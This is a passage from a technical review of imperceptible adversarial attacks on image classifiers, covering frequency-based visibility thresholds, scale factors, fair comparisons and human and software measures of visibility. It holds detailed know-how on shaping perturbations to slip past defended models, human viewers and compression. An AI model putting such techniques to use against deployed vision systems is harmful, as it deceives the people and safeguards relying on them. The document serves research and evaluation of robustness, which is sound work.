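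One option is to drop the sign, because the sign gives every pixel a step of the same size and so changes the direction of the perturbation. If the gradient is 0.5 at one pixel and 0.1 at another, taking the sign turns the step about 34 degrees away from the gradient. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sign with the gradient itself, rescaled to a suitable length, and kept the usual clipping to the pixel limit. This improved transfer to ordinary models by 11.3% on average and to defended models by 7.0%.

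Dropping the sign is a poor explanation on its own for why FSA narrowed the gap between the two groups of models. If it had the same effect in FSA as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, it would have helped against both groups, but slightly more against ordinary models, which would have widened the gap. Their experiment can't rule out an interaction with frequency weighting or step length, though, because they did not weight the gradient by frequency and their step lengths differed from FSA's.

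The frequencies in the perturbation offer another explanation. The low-frequency attacks of Sharma and colleagues did about equally well against ordinary and adversarially trained models, which closely resembles FSA's results. They beat unrestricted attacks only against defended models. The models were also similar, since Sharma and colleagues too computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and used target models from the same 2017 competition.

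Their explanation is that adversarial training had taught the models to resist mainly high-frequency perturbations. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) offers some support. It compared clean and adversarial versions of 200 small CIFAR-10 images and found the greatest changes at middle and high frequencies for every attack it tried. But it divided each change by the size of the original coefficient, which exaggerates high-frequency changes because fine patterns usually have small coefficients in photographs. Maiya and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies mattered most for ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

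The problem is that FSA's weights favour high frequencies, because those have the highest base thresholds. Contrast masking reduces this difference in thresholds but doesn't normally reverse it. Suppose a textured block has a coefficient of 100 at (1,3) and one of 5 at (7,7). With Deng and Karam's base thresholds and the masking exponent from Zhang, Lin and Xue's model, the threshold at (1,3) rises from 3.2 to about 11, while the threshold at (7,7) stays at 34.4, still about three times as high.

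FSA's perturbations could still contain more low-frequency energy than DIM's if the surrogate's gradient is strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh the thresholds. DIM takes the sign at every step, which spreads some of that energy to higher frequencies. Wang, Feng and colleagues show pictures of the perturbations but don't measure their frequencies, so the frequency explanation is possible but untested.

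FSA probably brought a large gain on the adversarially trained models because they had not been trained on perturbations like it. Their training used sign attacks with a uniform pixel limit, and Sharma and colleagues point out that training against one kind of distortion does not protect a model against others. SSA, which varies the limit from place to place but keeps the sign, brought almost no gain on these models, whereas FSA changes the whole shape of the noise. Deng and Karam's universal perturbation, which did obey frequency limits, also did more damage to defended networks than a pixel-bounded one. If this explanation is right, FSA's advantage would shrink once a defender included FSA images in the training set.

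An experiment could separate these explanations by running the attack with and without the sign, using both frequency-dependent and equal thresholds in each case. Wang, Feng and colleagues did not test unsigned steps with equal thresholds or signed steps with frequency-dependent thresholds.

### How the results have aged

Apparently no one has published a replication of FSA on newer models. The baselines are also outdated. In tests by Dai and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16 grey levels, DIM succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 96% for OPS, the strongest attack they tried. These are averages over eight models, including the surrogate and several vision transformers.

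Using a stronger attack can also produce cleaner images than distributing the distortion carefully. With a limit of 16 grey levels, OPS distorts an image much more than a simple iterated attack does, but the simple attack succeeds only 32% of the time. OPS can reach that rate with a much smaller limit, and its images then score better on the paper's software measures of image quality.

Dai and colleagues also tested a later relative of SSA, called PS Attack, which builds a spatial JND map into the pixel limit. This time the surrogate was a vision transformer. They compared the attacks at settings where each succeeded about 63% of the time:

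| Attack | Means of hiding the perturbation | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PS Attack | spatial JND map | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | smoothing of the perturbation's spectrum | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | maps of the regions that matter to the classifier | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| OPS with the added penalty | fewer pixels at the limit | 0.042 | 4.83 |

The attack with the JND map did worst on both measures, but visibility thresholds may still be useful. The attacks also differ in how they estimate the gradient, and a weak estimate forces an attack to use more distortion. PS Attack also uses no information about frequency. FSA's weights could multiply the gradient from OPS as easily as the one from DIM, and combining them with OPS would be a fairer test of what frequency thresholds can still add.

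Other researchers have continued to adapt perturbations to each image's frequencies, though not necessarily with visibility thresholds. According to Doshisha University, Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation, a method by Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in December 2025, limits the noise with an envelope that follows the shape of the image's own spectrum. This allows stronger noise at frequencies where the image is strong. Contrast masking does too, but thresholds such as Watson's rise more slowly than the image's coefficients and also account for the eye's different sensitivity to each frequency.

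## Scaling the thresholds to trade image quality against attack success

Each attack that uses JND thresholds multiplies them by a scale factor. Deng and Karam added theirs for flexibility. Wang, Feng and colleagues cite informal tests in which exceeding the thresholds occasionally did not make images look much worse. A larger factor makes an attack stronger but lowers image quality. How much quality is lost for a given gain in strength depends on how the attack distributes the extra distortion.

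### What a single factor changes

Multiplying every threshold by $s$ lets each coefficient change $s$ times as much. The largest permitted squared error is proportional to $s^2$, so each doubling of $s$ lowers the minimum PSNR by 6 decibels. Watson's pooled error is proportional to $s$.

Above $s=1$, the attacker can no longer claim that each change is below its own threshold, and detection becomes likely quickly. If we read Watson's exponent of 4 as probability summation, an observer who looks for a single change of $s$ JNDs on plain grey sees it with probability

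$$1-2^{-s^4},$$

which is 4% at half a JND, 50% at one and 97% at one and a half. At two JNDs the observer almost never misses it. Texture can hide much larger changes, but a fixed table of thresholds takes no account of texture.

If every coefficient is at its limit, scaling the limits and the perturbation together leaves each frequency band's share of the perturbation's energy unchanged. An attacker who recomputes the perturbation for a larger $s$ may get different shares. In Deng and Karam's universal perturbation, low-frequency changes reached their limits more often than high-frequency ones, so raising all the limits together would probably increase the low-frequency changes most. The image would then deteriorate faster than if the shares stayed fixed.

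A linear approximation explains why the success rate rises and then levels off. Let $g$ be the classifier's score for the correct label minus its score for a rival, and $G_k$ the gradient of $g$ with respect to coefficient $k$. Moving every coefficient to its limit in the harmful direction lowers $g$ by $s\sum_k \mathrm{JND}_k|G_k|$, so the label changes when $s$ reaches

$$s^*=\frac{g}{\sum_k \mathrm{JND}_k\,|G_k|}.$$

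Each image has its own $s^*$, and the success rate at factor $s$ is the share of images with $s^*\le s$. The success rate levels off once the only images left to fool are the most confidently classified ones.

In a transfer attack, the surrogate's gradient $G$ sets the signs of the perturbation, but its effect on the victim depends on the victim's own gradient $H$. The victim's score falls by $s\sum_k \mathrm{JND}_k\operatorname{sign}(G_k)H_k$. For some images this sum is negative, so increasing $s$ pushes the victim further towards the correct answer. The attack success rate can therefore level off well below 100% as $s$ grows, at least until the distortion is so large that the linear approximation fails.

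### λ, α and β have different units

| Factor | Attack | What it multiplies | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | Universal | the limit on each DCT coefficient | $\lambda$ frequency JNDs |
| $\alpha_0$ | Spatial (SSA) | the JND map times the sign of the gradient | $\alpha_0$ spatial JNDs |
| $\beta_0$ | Frequency (FSA) | the frequency thresholds times the gradient itself | no fixed limit |

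Although $\lambda$ and $\alpha_0$ both count JNDs, they count different kinds. On plain mid-grey the spatial map allows 3 grey levels, so $\alpha_0=2.35$ allows about 7. If those changes form the pattern (1,3), they amount to about nine frequency JNDs by Deng and Karam's table. Their own attack, with $\lambda=2$, would allow only two. (If the doubtful factor of 2 in their conversion is a mistake, the figures become about 4.6 and one.)

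The size of an FSA step depends on the size of the gradient as well as on $\beta_0$, so $\beta_0$ is not a number of JNDs. Multiplying the loss by 10 makes the gradient ten times as large, which leaves a signed attack unchanged but makes every FSA step ten times as large unless the attacker divides $\beta_0$ by 10.

MIM removes the dependence on the loss by dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values. But this introduces a dependence on image size, because a larger image spreads the same total over more values. A 299×299 image has 1.8 times as many values as a 224×224 image, so its average normalised gradient is correspondingly smaller and the same $\beta_0$ changes each coefficient less.

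Wang, Feng and colleagues used $\beta_0=50$ with FGSM, almost eight times the 6.5 they used with DIM. Yet the images were of similar quality, with FSIMc scores of 0.915 and 0.921.

To put all three attacks on one scale, a researcher can measure the finished perturbation instead of quoting the setting:

$$s_{\max}=\max_{k,b}\frac{|X^*_{k,b}-X_{k,b}|}{\mathrm{JND}_{k,b}} .$$

This is the largest change to any coefficient, measured in frequency JNDs. Watson's pooled error would give a second figure for the whole image. Wang, Feng and colleagues don't report either figure.

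### Sweeps of the scale factor

Deng and Karam report their universal attack only at $\lambda=2$, so their results don't show how the fooling rate depends on $\lambda$. Wang, Feng and colleagues varied the pixel limit $\varepsilon$, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$. In every case, larger values raised the average success rate over the six target models and lowered image quality. Two settings for each version of DIM show how much quality each method gave up:

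| Attack | Setting | Average success (%) | FSIMc |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DIM | $\varepsilon=10$ | 43.5 | 0.880 |
| DIM | $\varepsilon=14$ | 49.5 | 0.816 |
| SSA-DIM | $\alpha_0=1.75$ | 44.4 | 0.896 |
| SSA-DIM | $\alpha_0=2.35$ | 50.3 | 0.851 |
| FSA-DIM | $\beta_0=5.0$ | 45.0 | 0.941 |
| FSA-DIM | $\beta_0=6.5$ | 50.5 | 0.921 |

Each method's attack success rate rose by between 5.5 and 6 percentage points, while FSIMc fell by 0.064 for DIM, 0.045 for SSA and only 0.020 for FSA. FSA's images also had a higher FSIMc at 50.5% success than DIM's had at 43.5%.

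The researchers then made the comparison the other way round. They lowered $\varepsilon$ for each baseline until its image quality roughly matched that of SSA or FSA, and compared success rates:

| Attack | Its FSIMc | FSIMc of the weakened baseline | Gain in success (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SSA-FGSM | 0.814 | 0.801 | 1.9 |
| SSA-MIM | 0.855 | 0.851 | 3.0 |
| SSA-DIM | 0.851 | 0.851 | 4.5 |
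| FSA-FGSM | 0.915 | 0.913 | 10.1 |
| FSA-MIM | 0.928 | 0.924 | 11.5 |
| FSA-DIM | 0.921 | 0.923 | 13.1 |

The FGSM images were meant to match the SSA images in quality but scored slightly lower (0.801 against 0.814), so an exact match would have made SSA's gain a little larger.

The gains for FSA are large, but they are averages over three ordinary and three adversarially trained models, and FSA compared much better with DIM on the second group. Subtracting 13.1 points from FSA-DIM's 50.5% leaves 37.4% for DIM at matched quality, which is 12.1 points below its result at $\varepsilon=14$. If DIM's success fell by 12.1 points in each group, it would be 54.8% on ordinary models, close to FSA-DIM's 55.2%, and almost all of FSA-DIM's advantage would come from the adversarially trained models. Wang, Feng and colleagues don't give the matched-quality results for each group, so their evidence doesn't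 establish an advantage against ordinary models.

### Letting λ rise with frequency

One factor for all frequencies is only the simplest choice. In *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam attacked classifiers that identify materials and surfaces, such as fabric or gravel. They had found that relaxing the limits on high frequencies strengthened the attack without making it much easier to see, so they let $\lambda$ grow with the frequency $f$ of each pattern:

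$$\lambda(f)=\lambda_l\,[1-S(f)]+\lambda_h\,S(f),\qquad S(f)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f-f_c)}} .$$

$S$ rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1, so the factor moves from $\lambda_l$ at low frequencies to $\lambda_h$ at high ones. The cut-off $f_c$, where the two have equal weight, was 4 cycles per degree. The usual setting for $\lambda_l$ was 0, and $\lambda_h$ ranged from 1.5 to 3. With $\lambda_l=0$ and $\lambda_h=3$, the rule gives these limits:

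| Pattern | Frequency (cycles per degree) | $\lambda$ | Permitted change | Permitted change at fixed $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 34.6 |
| (0,1) | 2.06 | 0.38 | 4.6 | 24.5 |
| (0,2) | 4.13 | 1.59 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| (1,3) | 6.52 | 2.78 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| (7,7) | 20.42 | 3.00 | 103.2 | 68.8 |

The rule almost removes the flat pattern and tightly restricts the slowest fades, which cause blotches of false colour. The Ahumada–Peterson thresholds are also least reliable for these patterns. But the cut-off lies below the peak of visual sensitivity, which is at 5.4 cycles per degree for the assumed display, so 53 of the 64 patterns get more than 90% of $\lambda_h$, including (1,3), one of the patterns people see most easily. The permitted RMS change also rises from 23.5 grey levels at a fixed $\lambda$ of 2 to about 34.

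The texture attack trains a neural network to generate the perturbation. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each coefficient, and multiplying it by $\lambda(f)$ times the threshold keeps every coefficient within its limit without clipping. After training, the attacker discards the network and adds the same perturbation to every image. Deng and Karam call the method FTGAP after GAP, an earlier attack that uses the same kind of generator but limits the perturbation to 10 grey levels per pixel.

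They tested both on four classifiers for each of six texture datasets. These are the average fooling rates, in per cent:

| Dataset | $\lambda_l$ | $\lambda_h$ | GAP | FTGAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MINC | 0 | 3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| GTOS | 1 | 3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| DTD | 0 | 1.5 | 80.9 | 85.6 |
| 4DLF | 0 | 2.5 | 87.8 | 89.5 |
| FMD | 0 | 2.5 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| KTH | 0 | 2 | 76.1 | 79.4 |

The settings in the table differ for one of the four classifiers on DTD, 4DLF and KTH. Frequency limits also raised the average fooling rates of two other universal attacks across all six datasets, from 82.3% to 86.4% and from 81.8% to 87.2%.

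Deng and Karam ran a control that the FSA experiments lack. They replaced the thresholds with one constant for all frequencies, chosen to give a similar fooling rate, and found the resulting perturbation more visible. So varying the thresholds by frequency made the perturbation less visible than moving to DCT coefficients alone did. But the evidence for lower visibility is limited to example images and a software measure of texture similarity, and the measure ranked one example differently from Deng and Karam's own judgement.

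They also varied the settings for one classifier on 4DLF, a set of material photographs. Raising $\lambda_l$ or $\lambda_h$ increased the fooling rate and made the perturbation more visible, but raising $\lambda_h$ increased fooling more and visibility less. With $\lambda_l=0$ and $\lambda_h=3$, lowering the cut-off below 4 cycles per degree no longer raised the fooling rate. Lower cut-offs mainly let the perturbation use the flat pattern and the slowest fades, so these apparently added little to the attack on this classifier. In the earlier attack on Inception-v3, by contrast, adding the low band to the other two raised the fooling rate by 11 points.

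Deng and Karam chose $\lambda_l$ and $\lambda_h$ for each dataset by trial, to balance attack strength and visibility. The competing attacks kept a limit of 10 grey levels throughout, so some of FTGAP's advantage may come from tuning.

Raising $\lambda_h$ can also determine whether a perturbation survives JPEG compression. If the original coefficient is zero, compression at quality 50 erases any change to (7,7) below 1.44 JNDs, but rounds a change of two JNDs up to a full quantization step of 99. A change to (4,4) has to reach 4.2 JNDs to survive, and a change to (1,3) has to reach 3.0. For coefficients near zero, scaling therefore affects the compressed image abruptly, at different factors for different patterns.

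### Limits shaped by the image's own spectrum

Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP) shapes its noise in the DCT domain to fit an envelope based on the image's spectrum, rather than starting from visibility thresholds. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), it preserved structure and texture better than existing attacks in tests on images of house numbers, ordinary objects and textures, and it better withstood JPEG compression and blurring.

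If the envelope is proportional to the size of the image's coefficients, doubling a coefficient doubles the permitted noise. Under Watson's masking rule, the permitted noise would rise by 62%, and under the later DCT models by about 28%. A proportional envelope also follows the usual spectrum of photographs, whose energy is concentrated at low frequencies. JPEG's rounding steps are small there, which could explain the resistance to compression. IFAP may also place much of its noise where frequency thresholds are tight, because a strong coarse pattern gets a large allowance whether or not people are sensitive to changes in it.

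The researchers introduced Frequency Cosine Similarity, which compares the shape of the noise's spectrum with that of the image. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall size, so doubling the noise leaves the score unchanged. The measure can confirm that the noise has the intended spectral shape, but it can't help choose a scale factor.

*T-MLA* (2025) does nearly the reverse in an attack on neural networks that compress images. It uses wavelets, which represent an image by localised patterns at several sizes. For a wavelet coefficient $w$ and a noise setting $n$, the change is approximately

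$$n\,\operatorname{sign}(w)\,e^{-|w|} .$$

T-MLA adds the most noise to small coefficients, while a coefficient of size 3 receives about 5% of the maximum. The paper presents this as a perceptual advantage because it preserves strong structures, but contrast masking predicts that larger coefficients hide more noise. T-MLA also gives each wavelet scale its own noise budget, because coarse scales have larger coefficients and a single limit would not suit every scale.

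### A single limit on a weighted sum

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, replace separate limits with one limit on the whole perturbation. They describe it with Gabor patterns, which are waves that fade out away from a centre. These patterns overlap, and there are more of them than pixels. If $\Psi$ is the matrix that measures how strongly a perturbation $\delta$ contains each pattern, the constraint is

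$$\delta^\top M\,\delta\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad M=\Psi^*D\,\Psi ,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of weights and $\Psi^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $\Psi$. The permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid instead of a box, so a large change in one direction leaves less room for changes in others.

Gabor patterns resemble the responses of cells in the visual cortex, and Kouni and colleagues mention this link to human perception. Their weights do not come from visibility thresholds, though. They depend on how much each pattern overlaps with the rest and reduce the influence of redundant ones. A perceptual version is easy to write with DCT coefficients:

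$$\sum_k\left(\frac{\Delta_k}{\mathrm{JND}_k}\right)^2\le P^2 .$$

This is Watson's error pooling with an exponent of 2. It would limit the total visible error directly, which separate limits cannot do.

On photographs from ImageNet, their attack transferred between ordinary models in 74.5% of cases, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness, and 32.8% for an attack based on Fourier frequencies. Between adversarially trained or otherwise defended models, the rates were 63.4%, 30.9% and 32.1%. The main comparison of image quality is a set of example images scored with SSIM, an automated measure of structural similarity. The success rates are impressive, but the comparison depends on what counts as an equal budget, because the other attacks were limited to 4 grey levels per pixel.

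### Learning the balance

An attacker can also give up fixed limits and penalise visible distortion during the search. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine ten existing attacks. At each stage, DASH takes a weighted average of the images that these attacks produce and passes the result to the next stage. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$1.3\,p_y(x^*)+\big[1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x^*)\big],$$

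where $p_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The factor 1.3 now plays the part of the scale factor, since a larger value favours success over similarity. But it sets only a preference, and no single image has to meet a limit on its distortion.

Varying the number of stages gives a clear example of attack success levelling off. The attacker had full access to the target, an adversarially trained classifier of small images. The success rates are averages over tests with no further protection and tests with four image-cleaning defences. SSIM runs from 0 to 100 here, and a lower LPIPS means a smaller perceptual difference.

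| Stages | Average success (%) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51.9 | 98.5 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 94.6 | 0.0115 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 0.0139 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 0.0190 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 0.0209 |

The second stage almost doubled the success rate. The next three added only half a percentage point, while perceptual distortion, measured by LPIPS, rose by 82%. A sweep of $\lambda$ or $\beta_0$ could also find the point after which more distortion barely raises success, but only if it continued until success stopped rising.

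### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Two attacks with the same nominal budget can differ greatly in actual distortion. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a study of perturbations that protect faces from recognition software, compares spreading the change over the whole picture with concentrating it on the face. Both versions have an average budget of 16 grey levels, but the peak is 32 when the change is concentrated and 16 when it is spread out. The paper acknowledges that it equalises only the average.

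Frequency and pixel bounds have the same problem, and the equivalent pixel limit depends on which quantity the researcher matches. The next table uses Deng and Karam's thresholds.

| Quantity held equal | Pixel limit equivalent to one JND | Pixel limit equivalent to two JNDs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volume of the permitted set | 8.1 | 16.3 |
| Largest RMS change | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Largest change to one pixel | 75 | 151 |

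Kouni and colleagues matched the perturbation sets by volume, which they call common practice. This favours the pixel bound when the other set is round, because a ball with the same volume as the pixel cube allows an RMS change of only $0.48\varepsilon$. When the other set is stretched, matching by volume can favour that set instead. Doubling half of an ellipsoid's axes and halving the rest leaves its volume unchanged but doubles the largest RMS change. The attacker needs only one effective direction and can choose a long one. Matching volumes therefore doesn't ensure equal distortion, let alone equal visibility.

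Attacks with the same pixel limit can still produce images of different quality. Dai and colleagues cite a benchmark of 23 transfer attacks, all limited to 16 grey levels, in which many of the most successful attacks produced worse-looking images than a plain iterated gradient attack. A comparison should therefore vary the strength of every attack and plot success against image quality, because the ranking of attacks may change with strength.

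The measure of quality must also be independent of the attack. DASH trains on SSIM, so a high SSIM score is partly a result of that training, and LPIPS is a better check. An attack that uses JND thresholds would have a similar advantage if its designers judged it by a pooled error based on the same thresholds.

All attacks should also use the same images, surrogate and target models, with results for ordinary and defended models reported separately. The attacks should have the same number of steps and the same stopping rule, because an attack that stops at the first success changes the image less than one that always runs every step. Older attacks should get as much tuning as new ones. When Nafi and colleagues tuned the CW attack, introduced in 2016, it sometimes achieved both higher success and higher similarity than newer attacks designed for visual quality.

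## Whether people notice perturbations that respect the thresholds

Apparently nobody has run an experiment on whether people can detect perturbations that stay within frequency JND thresholds. Deng and Karam judged visibility from example images. Wang, Feng and colleagues asked viewers to rate quality rather than detect changes, and their frequency attack (FSA) doesn't clip its changes to the thresholds.

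### The opinion test

For each of their three baseline attacks, Wang, Feng and colleagues randomly picked 50 images from the baseline, 50 from the version with a spatial JND map and 50 from the version with frequency thresholds. Ten volunteers saw each altered image beside its original for two seconds, then gave a score from 1 to 5. Each average is based on 500 ratings from only ten people. The paper doesn't describe the screen, the viewing distance or the lighting.

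The FSA images averaged between 3.58 and 3.80 on the volunteers' scale, where 3 meant fair quality with acceptable distortion and 4 meant good quality with slight distortion. Taken literally, these scores mean that the typical FSA image had visible distortion. The paper calls these images "almost imperceptible", but on the scale those words describe grade 5. The scale had no grade for seeing no difference at all.

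The description of the test mentions no pairs of identical images, which would have shown how people score an image with no distortion. If volunteers gave such pairs 4.5 on average, a score of 3.8 would be a drop of only 0.7. The viewing conditions could bias the scores either way, since a two-second view makes differences harder to spot but having the original alongside makes them easier to spot. The comparison between attacks is more trustworthy, because any habit of scoring low would affect all of them. FSA scored 1.4 to 2 points higher than its baselines, so its images almost certainly looked better.

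### Why a rating is not a threshold

A detection threshold depends on how many people see a change, whereas an average rating also depends on how much the change bothers them. An attack could average 3.8 because 80% of the ratings were 4 and the rest were 3, in which case everyone saw some distortion in every image. It could also average 3.8 because 70% of the ratings were 5 and 30% were 1, in which case most of the images looked nearly perfect.

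Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?*, measured how the two relate for compressed video. Twenty people watched on 55-inch televisions at home and compared each video with its reference. An earlier experiment had found the compression level at which a quarter of viewers notice a difference. On the rating scale, 5 meant imperceptible and 4 meant perceptible but not annoying, so the expected average at that level was

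$$0.75\times5+0.25\times4=4.75 .$$

The measured average was 4.79, after the researchers had shifted all scores so that the reference itself scored 5.

Inferring a JND level from a rating is much less reliable. Videos one JND step further down averaged 4.51, with a 95% confidence interval (4.31 to 4.72) that overlaps the interval for the level above (4.64 to 4.93), so a video that scores 4.7 could belong to either level. Only 10.7% of the videos showed a statistically significant drop in rating between the reference and the level that a quarter of viewers can detect. A rating test with 10 or 20 people can therefore find no difference even when many viewers would see one.

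By the same arithmetic, a change that half of viewers notice would average 4.5 on this scale. FSA's scores are well below that, but the two scales have different labels and one study used video, so the scores can't be converted into JNDs.

Researchers can calibrate an opinion scale with a separate detection experiment. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) did this with five observers, who each judged 20 levels of distortion 15 times, giving 1,500 forced choices in total. The detection threshold, set at 75% on the fitted curve, was 0.44 on a normalised opinion scale, with an uncertainty of 0.05. Better viewing conditions also help. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), 18 people rated adversarial images on a scale whose top grade was "imperceptible". They did so in a grey-walled laboratory with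 controlled lighting, in sessions of at most 20 minutes.

### What a twofold zoom does

The frequency thresholds assume a fixed viewing distance, 60 cm in Deng and Karam's attack. Halving the distance, or doubling the size of the picture, halves the frequency of every DCT pattern and brings the fine ones closer to the peak of visual sensitivity. By the Ahumada–Peterson formula, a one-JND change to the finest pattern, (7,7), becomes a change of 5.4 JNDs. The next table shows the effect on three other patterns.

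| Pattern | Threshold at 60 cm | Threshold at 30 cm | One-JND change at 60 cm, as seen from 30 cm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1,3) | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 JNDs |
| (4,4) | 8.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 JNDs |
| (5,5) | 13.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 JNDs |
| (7,7) | 34.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 JNDs |

The pattern (1,3) seems to become harder to see because its frequency drops below the peak, where the formula is doubtful. With the flat curve from the 1993 revision, the pattern's threshold would hardly change. At fourfold zoom, the threshold for (7,7) falls to 3.9, so the original one-JND change is almost nine times as large. These figures assume that the software enlarges the picture without smoothing. Many programs blend neighbouring pixels, which weakens the finest patterns somewhat.

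Raising the limits at high frequencies makes a perturbation especially likely to become visible when a viewer zooms in. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* allows up to three JNDs at high frequencies, so coefficient (7,7) may change by 103. At twofold zoom, a change of that size is 16 JNDs.

A sharper screen has the opposite effect. Deng and Karam's display has 80 pixels per inch. At twice that density and the same 60 cm viewing distance, the threshold for (4,4) rises from 8.0 to 55 and (7,7) becomes practically invisible, although coarse patterns such as (0,1) become easier to see. An attacker who publishes an image file can't control the screen or the zoom.

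Both groups also judged images under viewing conditions that don't match their thresholds. Deng and Karam could recognise the texture of their full-band perturbation only in enlarged details. Wang, Feng and colleagues advise readers to zoom in to compare their examples. Enlarging an image makes the test stricter, but it can't confirm a threshold calculated for normal size.

### What the quality scores measure

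Because studies with viewers are slow, attack papers rely mostly on software. Wang, Feng and colleagues used three automatic scores.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Its multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeatedly blurs both images and halves their width and height. It compares contrast and structure at every size, but brightness only at the smallest. A perturbation made of very fine patterns mostly disappears at the first halving, so it mainly affects the full-size comparison.

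FSIMc compares two images by their colour, the strength of their brightness gradients and their phase congruency, which is high where waves of many frequencies line up, as they do at an edge. The score gives more weight to places with high phase congruency. That could be a problem when measuring adversarial noise, because a smooth sky may count for little in the average, even though faint noise is easiest to see there.

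NIQE measures only how natural the altered image looks, so it can't show whether anything has changed. A grainy photograph may score badly before any attack, and a perturbation that resembles natural texture may barely worsen the score. The change from each original's score would be useful, but Wang, Feng and colleagues report NIQE only for the altered images.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well such scores work near the visibility threshold. Their data cover 300 compressed versions of five photographs, which online viewers had compared in sets of three. Some comparisons enlarged the picture, doubled the errors and alternated the versions ten times a second, so that even differences below the normal threshold could be measured. A statistical model then placed every image on a scale of JNDs, and 115 of the 300 were within one JND of the original.

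The next table gives the rank correlation between several automatic measures and the viewers' results, where 1 means identical ordering. The last column gives the root-mean-square error for the 115 images nearest to their originals. The next part describes HDR-VDP-3 and ColorVideoVDP, which are models of human vision.

| Measure | Correlation, all images | Correlation, up to one JND | Error, up to one JND (JNDs) |
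|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.812 | 0.784 | 0.41 |
| FSIMc | 0.875 | 0.633 | 0.40 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.927 | 0.855 | 0.22 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.929 | 0.873 | 0.22 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.960 | 0.852 | 0.18 |

Below one JND, FSIMc ranked the images less accurately than PSNR, which does not model human vision. An error of 0.4 JNDs is also large on a range from 0 to 1. Above one JND, FSIMc was nearly as good as MS-SSIM, with correlations of 0.734 and 0.763 respectively. FSIMc can therefore support the finding that FSA images look better than heavily distorted baseline images, but it is poor evidence that FSA images look the same as their originals.

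These tests used compression errors, and adversarial noise may affect the scores differently. One way to check is to test each measure on simple patterns. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* adds small striped patches to a plain field at many frequencies and contrasts, then compares each measure's response with the human contrast sensitivity function. According to Mohammadi and colleagues' summary of the results, SSIM overstates differences at high frequencies, and MS-SSIM largely corrects this. An attack that follows frequency thresholds puts much of its energy at high frequencies, so SSIM would probably overstate how visible it is.

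### Visible-difference predictors

A visible-difference predictor models the early stages of human vision to estimate whether people will see a difference on a particular display. Such predictors date back to the early 1990s, and some are based on Watson's DCT model. *ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent one that handles colour and video as well as still images.

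ColorVideoVDP first converts both images into the light the display would emit, using its peak brightness, its black level and the room light it reflects. It calculates the number of pixels per degree from the screen's size and resolution and the viewing distance. It then splits each image into a light-dark signal and two colour signals, and splits those into frequency bands. In each band, it estimates how visible the difference is, accounting for contrast sensitivity and masking, including masking of one signal by another. Finally, it combines the differences into one score.

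ColorVideoVDP covers much of what a table of DCT thresholds leaves out. It adds up errors across the picture, treats a red–green tint differently from a change in brightness, and doesn't depend on a grid of 8×8 blocks. MS-SSIM and FSIMc have no display model, so they give the same score at any viewing distance. With ColorVideoVDP, a researcher can enter 60 cm and then 30 cm to see how much more visible a perturbation becomes when a viewer zooms in.

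The papers on attacks with frequency thresholds report no such scores. ColorVideoVDP didn't exist in 2020, but HDR-VDP-2, an older predictor for still images, had been available since 2011.

A good ColorVideoVDP score would still not prove that a perturbation is invisible. Mantiuk and colleagues trained the metric on video compression, rescaling and display faults, and its scale measures loss of quality, not the probability of detection. It does not model glare or the way some parts of a picture attract attention. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, it had the smallest error below one JND but ranked the images no better than MS-SSIM. HDR-VDP-3, which has a setting for detection, ranked them slightly better, so it would be sensible to run it alongside ColorVideoVDP.

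### Detection studies of adversarial images

Several groups have asked people to detect adversarial changes, though none of the studies below used frequency thresholds. The closest to doing so is *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019), which confined a perturbation to visually complex parts of the picture. Its 35 participants saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different". A third of the pairs were two copies of the original, a third contained an ordinary attack and a third contained the confined one.

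On average, participants called fewer than half of the ordinary attack pairs identical, but more than half of the hidden ones. This supports the idea that texture masks adversarial noise. However, participants called the hidden pairs identical significantly less often than the true copies, so they noticed at least some of the changes. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that people don't perceive the hidden perturbations as different from the originals.

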